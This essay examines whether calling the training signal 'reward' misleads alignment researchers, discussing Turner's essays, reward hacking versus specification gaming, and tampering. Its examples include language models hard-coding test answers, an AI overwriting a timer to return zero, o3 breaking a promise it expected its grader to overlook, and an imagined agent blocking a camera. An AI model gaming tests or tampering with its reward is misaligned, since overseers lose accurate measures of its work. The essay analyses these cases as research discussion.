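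Turner accuses Bengio of claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximisers by definition. The accusation goes too far, since Bengio's paper allows that training can produce other goals, but the paper's argument about tampering still depends on the assumption that training produces reward-maximisers.

### Should critics attack the word or the argument?

Several people who replied to Turner in 2024 agreed that the terms were suggestive but doubted that they did much harm. One thought the terms weren't so bad for people who had used them enough in technical work. Another pointed out that "expectation" in mathematics means a weighted average and has nothing to do with anticipation. This commenter thought it better to criticise arguments than vocabulary, and said that critics should assume a speaker isn't confused until the speaker reasons badly with a loaded term, when they can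 unpack the term and show the mistake.

Turner answered that he generally criticises wording only when he also sees a mistake in reasoning. He had first noticed people's wording, then talked to them and found errors that matched it, and he concluded that many people were confused. These conversations are better evidence than the wording alone, but Turner was looking for the errors and judged them himself. He worried most about newcomers, who haven't yet learned to ignore the words' ordinary meanings.

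Experienced readers can misunderstand each other too. In the discussion of Turner's *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader admitted to saying "RL makes the AI want to get reward" all the time. The reader meant only that the AI does things an untampered reward function would score highly, and thought nobody expects an AI to care about literal reward. Another reader found it plausible that an AI would, because many people would wirehead themselves if they reliably could. The two could both accept that sentence while expecting different things from an AI with access to its own reward.

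Even so, the advice to attack arguments works better on the three cases above. A critic looking for suspect words would flag Cotra's "incentivized", which she had defined, and Yudkowsky's "reward signal", which follows an explicit "even if". The same critic might miss the bear example, because no one lists "fish" as a suspect word.

Turner also wrote in 2024 that much of the case for AI accidents "comes down to a set of subtle word games". When a commenter challenged this, he said the essay wasn't meant to support the claim, though he still believed it. Yudkowsky's and Cotra's arguments count against the claim because neither depends on the word "reward", though either may be wrong for other reasons.

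### The critics' own words

The replacements aren't neutral either. Turner concedes that "reinforcement" is only better than "reward", not neutral. It suggests only strengthening, although updates can do more than that. "Update signal" could describe something that changes a network in any direction, so it leaves out that policy-gradient updates tend on average to raise expected reward. A reader who hears only that reward updates the system may forget to ask what it selects for.

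Turner's picture of reward as a chisel can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Reward could change a network's weights so that the network pursues reward, and the late copy of o3 acted on its estimate of what its grader rewarded. Yet someone might argue that reward only chisels the network, so the network won't pursue reward. The gap in this argument is easier to see without the metaphor, because a network could still pursue a number that was used to change its weights.

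Another of Turner's essays includes an analogy, written by ChatGPT, in which a loss function (the score that training is meant to lower) represents human values no more than a hammer represents an architect's design. The analogy is partly right, but a reward function contains far more information about the result than a hammer does. A builder can use the same hammer for any house, while rewarding a robot for binning rubbish produces a very different robot from rewarding it for standing still.

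The title *Reward is not the optimization target* caused its own misunderstanding because it doesn't specify whose target it means. Expected reward is the target of the training algorithm, and Turner was denying only that it would become the main target of the trained policy. In September 2023, more than a year after publishing the essay, he added a note saying that the essay concerned policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A reply by another writer, *reward is the optimization target*, offers a narrower version of the claim, in which such training "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximise reward. It adds that researchers who design the algorithms certainly do aim at reward. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't predict what training usually produces.

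### One name for two kinds of behaviour

When language models began cheating on programming tests, people asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" had proved him wrong. He had drafted a post conceding part of the point before he remembered that his essay wasn't about that kind of behaviour.

Turner blames the 2016 definition of reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues, which covers both specification gaming and reward tampering. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test is only gaming its specification, but calling that reward hacking makes it sound as though the model went after the reward itself. He thinks that if everyone had said "specification gaming" instead, few people would have seen a conflict with his essay.

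A later formal definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), doesn't mention the system's motives either. It compares a proxy reward, which designers use, with the true reward they care about. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Suppose our robot's proxy reward is 1 for each object it bins, but its designer values binning a piece of rubbish at 1 and binning a document at −10. A robot that bins two crisp packets gets 2 on both measures. If it also bins a contract, its proxy return rises to 3 while its true return falls to −8. The proxy is therefore hackable, even if the robot doesn't know it has a reward.

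Turner distinguishes specification gaming from "reward optimization", in which an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. One reader doubted that this distinction was natural, citing an AI that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, much like a camera. Overwriting the timer is tampering, but what an AI tampers with doesn't show whether it was aiming for reward or had learned a trick.

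| | Leaves the reward mechanism alone | Alters the mechanism or its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No notion of reward | The CoastRunners boat, circling for points | Eurisko's rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries |
| Acts on beliefs about reward | The late copy of o3, breaking a promise it believed its grader would overlook | Cohen's imagined agent, holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera |

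The 2016 term covers all four boxes. Turner's two categories fit the top left and bottom right boxes, but neither clearly fits the other two.

### Did the word change what researchers did?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether the word "reward" changes what researchers expect. Someone could run one cheaply by describing the same robot to two groups of students, with "reward" in one description and "reinforcement" in the other, and asking both groups what the robot will do at the button.

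Without such a study, we have to rely partly on people's accounts of themselves. Turner's account of his 3,000 hours is one. A commenter called mesaoptimizer also reported having made this sort of mistake dozens of times. The username is a term for a trained model that does its own optimising, and the commenter no longer endorsed it. Sam Ringer said the CoinRun agent had puzzled him until he stopped thinking of models as getting reward. These accounts are probably sincere, but they all come from people who changed their minds. Researchers whom the word never misled have no reason to write about it, and those it still misleads can't report a mistake they haven't noticed.

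Predictions are another source of evidence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He expected such systems to wirehead as they became more intelligent, so he thought the method was an unpromising way to give an AI good values. Turner calls this nonsense, and points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback later became a standard tool for making language models behave well. That success doesn't refute Bostrom's warning, which was about more intelligent systems, but his verdict was a poor prediction of how useful the method would be over the next decade. One of his defenders notes that Bostrom had algorithms other than REINFORCE in mind.

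It's harder to show that the word itself misled researchers. Turner guesses that control theorists in the 1950s spoke of minimising cost, that reinforcement learning researchers later spoke of maximising reward, and that Bostrom repeated the phrase. But people draw much the same conclusion from "cost" and "loss", which are not things anyone enjoys. Yudkowsky was writing about loss functions when he corrected people who assumed that training an AI on a target makes it pursue that target. The pleasant associations of "reward" can't explain that mistake. "Maximise" and "optimise" may mislead people more, because they can describe either what a training program does or what a trained system is trying to do.

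Researchers' choice of topics is just as ambiguous. Turner estimates that the field lost tens of thousands of researcher-hours to its early errors, including Bostrom's, but gives no count. Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about the camera both concern agents that choose actions to maximise reward. The reasoning would be the same if we called the quantity G0034. The word may have drawn researchers to such agents, but they may also have chosen them because an ideal maximiser is much easier to analyse than a trained network.

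That also makes Turner's 3,000 hours hard to interpret. His theorems were about optimal policies, and he now reads "optimal policy" as "reinforcement-maximizing policy". He could have proved the same theorems using that term. He regrets expecting them to describe trained networks, and the new term wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake.
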